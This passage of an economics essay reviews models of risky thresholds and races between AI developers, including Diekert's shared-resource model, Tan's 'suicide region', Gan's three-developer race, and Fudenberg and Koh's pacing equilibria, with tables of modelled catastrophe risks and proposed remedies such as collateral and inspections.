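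The students chose only once. Diekert argues that when people choose repeatedly, the sharp contrast between known and unknown thresholds disappears, because after each safe year they know a level at which they can all stop.

In his model, several users share a resource such as a coastal aquifer. Each gets an equal share of the amount already proved safe and can take some extra, which they keep even if taking it ruins the aquifer. If the aquifer survives, everyone shares the larger safe amount equally from the next year. The user who takes extra therefore keeps the gain at first, while everyone bears the risk. This leads users to take more than a single owner would, although the effect is weakened because they also benefit from what the others discover.

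As with a single decision-maker, all the experimenting happens in the first period, which Diekert compares to walking toward a cliff in the dark. If users don't cross the threshold in that period, they have no reason to risk going further, so they can all stay where they are without a contract. If their starting level is already valuable enough, nobody experiments, which is also what a single owner would choose.

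How much further rivals go depends heavily on how long each keeps its gains. The next table applies Diekert's sharing rule to the usual example, in which the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the discount rate is 3%, and crossing ends all benefits. The last column instead assumes that each developer keeps its own advance forever. The level reached equals the chance of catastrophe.

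| Number of developers | Level reached if all share the advance after a year | Level reached if each keeps its own advance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.94 |

So rivalry adds little danger if competitors catch up within a year, and a lot if customers stay with whichever company served them first.

Diekert's model also has an equilibrium in which everyone takes everything immediately. Restraint is useless if the others are about to ruin the resource, so expecting them to ruin it can make it happen. But holding back can still be the better choice when a developer strongly distrusts its rival. Suppose two developers have safely reached a combined level of 0.6, and each earns 0.3 a year. Deploying everything would bring a developer at most 0.4 more for one year and then nothing. It should hold back unless it is at least 98% sure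 that its rival is about to deploy everything. Diekert likewise finds, in an example of his own, that caution is better unless the probability of aggression is high.

This assumes that users affect each other only by adding to the risk of collapse. If they also use up the resource, the threat of a threshold may no longer produce the best outcome, though it can still produce a better one than having no threshold.

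### When only the developer that crosses pays

Some AI failures mainly hurt the company responsible. A chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice may bankrupt its developer and leave competitors unharmed and better informed. In such cases, having a rival can lead both companies to deploy more slowly, because each would prefer the other to go first.

Suppose the next step would earn either of two developers 1 a year forever, with a 5% chance of crossing a threshold that ruins only the company that takes the step. At a discount rate of 3%, the step is worth taking if ruin would cost the developer less than about 630. But if its rival will take the step next year, the developer can wait and see whether it is safe, losing only about one year's earnings. Waiting is then better if ruin would cost more than about 20. If each developer waits for the other, neither may move for a long time, even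 though either would have taken the step if it had no rival.

### Racing for a prize

Economists who model AI competition usually add a prize for being first. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they work toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at all mental work. When the same industry resources are split among more firms, the firms put a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and with greater risk. Above a critical market size, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. The result depends on speed and safety competing for the same resources, and would be weaker if safety work also improved products.

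Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a bleaker conclusion, that the size of a shared catastrophe has no effect on the decision to deploy. Two players, which could be companies or countries, can each deploy AGI first. It costs I to deploy and is safe with probability p, in which case the winner gets a prize V and the loser gets nothing. Otherwise, both lose D. The expected payoffs are

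deploying first: pV − (1 − p)D − I

letting the rival deploy: −(1 − p)D

The catastrophe appears in both lines and cancels out, so a player deploys as soon as V exceeds I/p. Without a rival, it would wait until V exceeded [I + (1 − p)D]/p. With p = 0.9, I = 1 and D = 100, a player without a rival deploys only when V exceeds 12.2, while one with a rival deploys when V exceeds 1.1. If D rises to 1,000, the first figure becomes 112 and the second stays at 1.1. Tan calls the gap between the two figures the "suicide region".

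The cancellation depends on the assumption that if one player holds back, the other deploys immediately and is just as likely to fail. Tan's players are fatalists in the sense that they don't expect holding back to reduce the risk. Suppose instead that there is a 10% chance that the rival holds back too and nobody deploys. The prize then has to be worth 2.2 when D is 100 and 12.2 when D is 1,000, so the size of the catastrophe matters again. Tan contrasts his model with one by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which stable cooperation is possible if the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of going first. He replies that their players choose before the race begins, whereas his are already in it.

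The problem gets worse when a developer believes it is safer than its rival. If it thinks its own AGI is 90% likely to be safe and its rival's 89%, and the harm from a catastrophe is D = 100, it would deploy even for a prize of zero. A larger catastrophe strengthens this motive. Tan sees the same reasoning in how the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI justify competing.

Tan's remedies change the payoffs. A developer could post collateral that it forfeits if it deploys without an independent safety certificate, which turns part of the shared loss into a private one. Collateral equal to both players' combined loss would be 2D. Tan admits that nobody could post that much, but smaller amounts would still delay deployment. Alternatively, the winner could share the prize with the loser, who would have to get about 48% of it in the example with D = 100.

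### How much of the speed comes from the prize

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quantifies the race among three developers, using the takeoff scenario from his work on risk ceilings. A catastrophe at any one developer destroys the value of all three. A developer that arrives earlier has a better chance of winning a commercial prize, and a one-year lead over two rivals who are level with each other raises that chance from 33% to 55%.

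When all three developers are level, a month's delay lowers a developer's expected value by 0.25% through discounting and by 2.5% through worse odds of winning. Because the developer bears only a third of the total hazard, the delay has to reduce that hazard by three times the combined loss, or about 8.3 percentage points, to be worthwhile. If all three slowed down together, their odds wouldn't change and they would count the whole hazard, so a reduction of 0.25 percentage points would be enough.

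| Case | Length of the transition | Chance of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Four developers racing | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three developers racing | 18 months | 75% |
| Two developers racing | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three developers, prize doesn't depend on speed | 55 months | 12% |
| Three developers under a common rule | 69 months | 6% |

Gan set the strength of the contest to make three developers race at the scenario's full speed, taking 18 months, so the model isn't evidence that a prize drives real developers. The share of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule that is attributed to the prize also depends on the order of the changes. Removing the prize first closes 91% of the gap, but removing it after making each developer count all of its own hazard closes only 39%. If the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the average for the two orders falls from 65% to 44%.

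The 69-month figure is not a recommendation for society either, because the common rule maximizes the developers' joint value without counting what customers lose by waiting or what everyone else loses in a catastrophe. The figure also depends on safety knowledge accumulating in the meantime. Without that, developers would not slow down, whether they were racing or following a common rule.

One developer's restraint still lowers the risk. If it cuts its capability research to almost nothing, as a common rule would require, its rivals cut theirs from 50% of their computing power to 35%. This lowers the chance of catastrophe to 57%, achieving about a quarter of the reduction that a common rule would bring.

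Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that six companies signed on 29 September. The accord sets no limit on speed, so each developer gains as much from racing as before. If the audits led every developer to raise the share of its computing power that it uses for safety from 5% to 25%, developers would also race harder, and the risk would fall only to 54%. A common rule with the same share for safety would lower it to 4%.

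Publishing every capability finding immediately would also slow the race to the pace of the common rule, because nobody could get ahead. As in the example with shared advances, rivals do little harm when leads don't last. But the model doesn't include foreign competitors, who could also read the findings.

### Rivals who can answer each other

Gan's developers each choose a fixed share of research at the start. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms watch each other and can change speed at any time. Safety research raises a safety threshold at a steady rate, and the firms face a hazard only while the more capable firm is above it.

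If the hazard is low, racing is the only equilibrium. If it is high, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not. When pacing, firms that are level with each other stay at the threshold as it rises. In between, both racing and pacing are equilibria, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. Suppose the threshold rises at half the firms' top speed, and racing together would raise each firm's profits by 6% a year. Pacing together is then worth more to both firms than racing together if the hazard of racing exceeds 3% a year.

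These firms therefore hold back more when the danger is greater, whereas Tan's firms do not respond to it. A firm that pauses doesn't lose the race at once, and it can expect a rival that also fears disaster to slow down rather than run far ahead. Faster safety research and greater patience both make pacing easier to sustain.

Secrecy makes mutual restraint harder to sustain. If firms can hide new capabilities until they deploy them, one that cheats can build up a lead before its rival responds, and cheating becomes more tempting as that delay grows. Inspections of internal models could therefore help even if the inspectors had no power to stop anyone.

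The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model also know exactly where the safety threshold is. The students in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments held back reliably only when they knew this, so pacing may be much harder to sustain among developers who disagree about where the threshold is.
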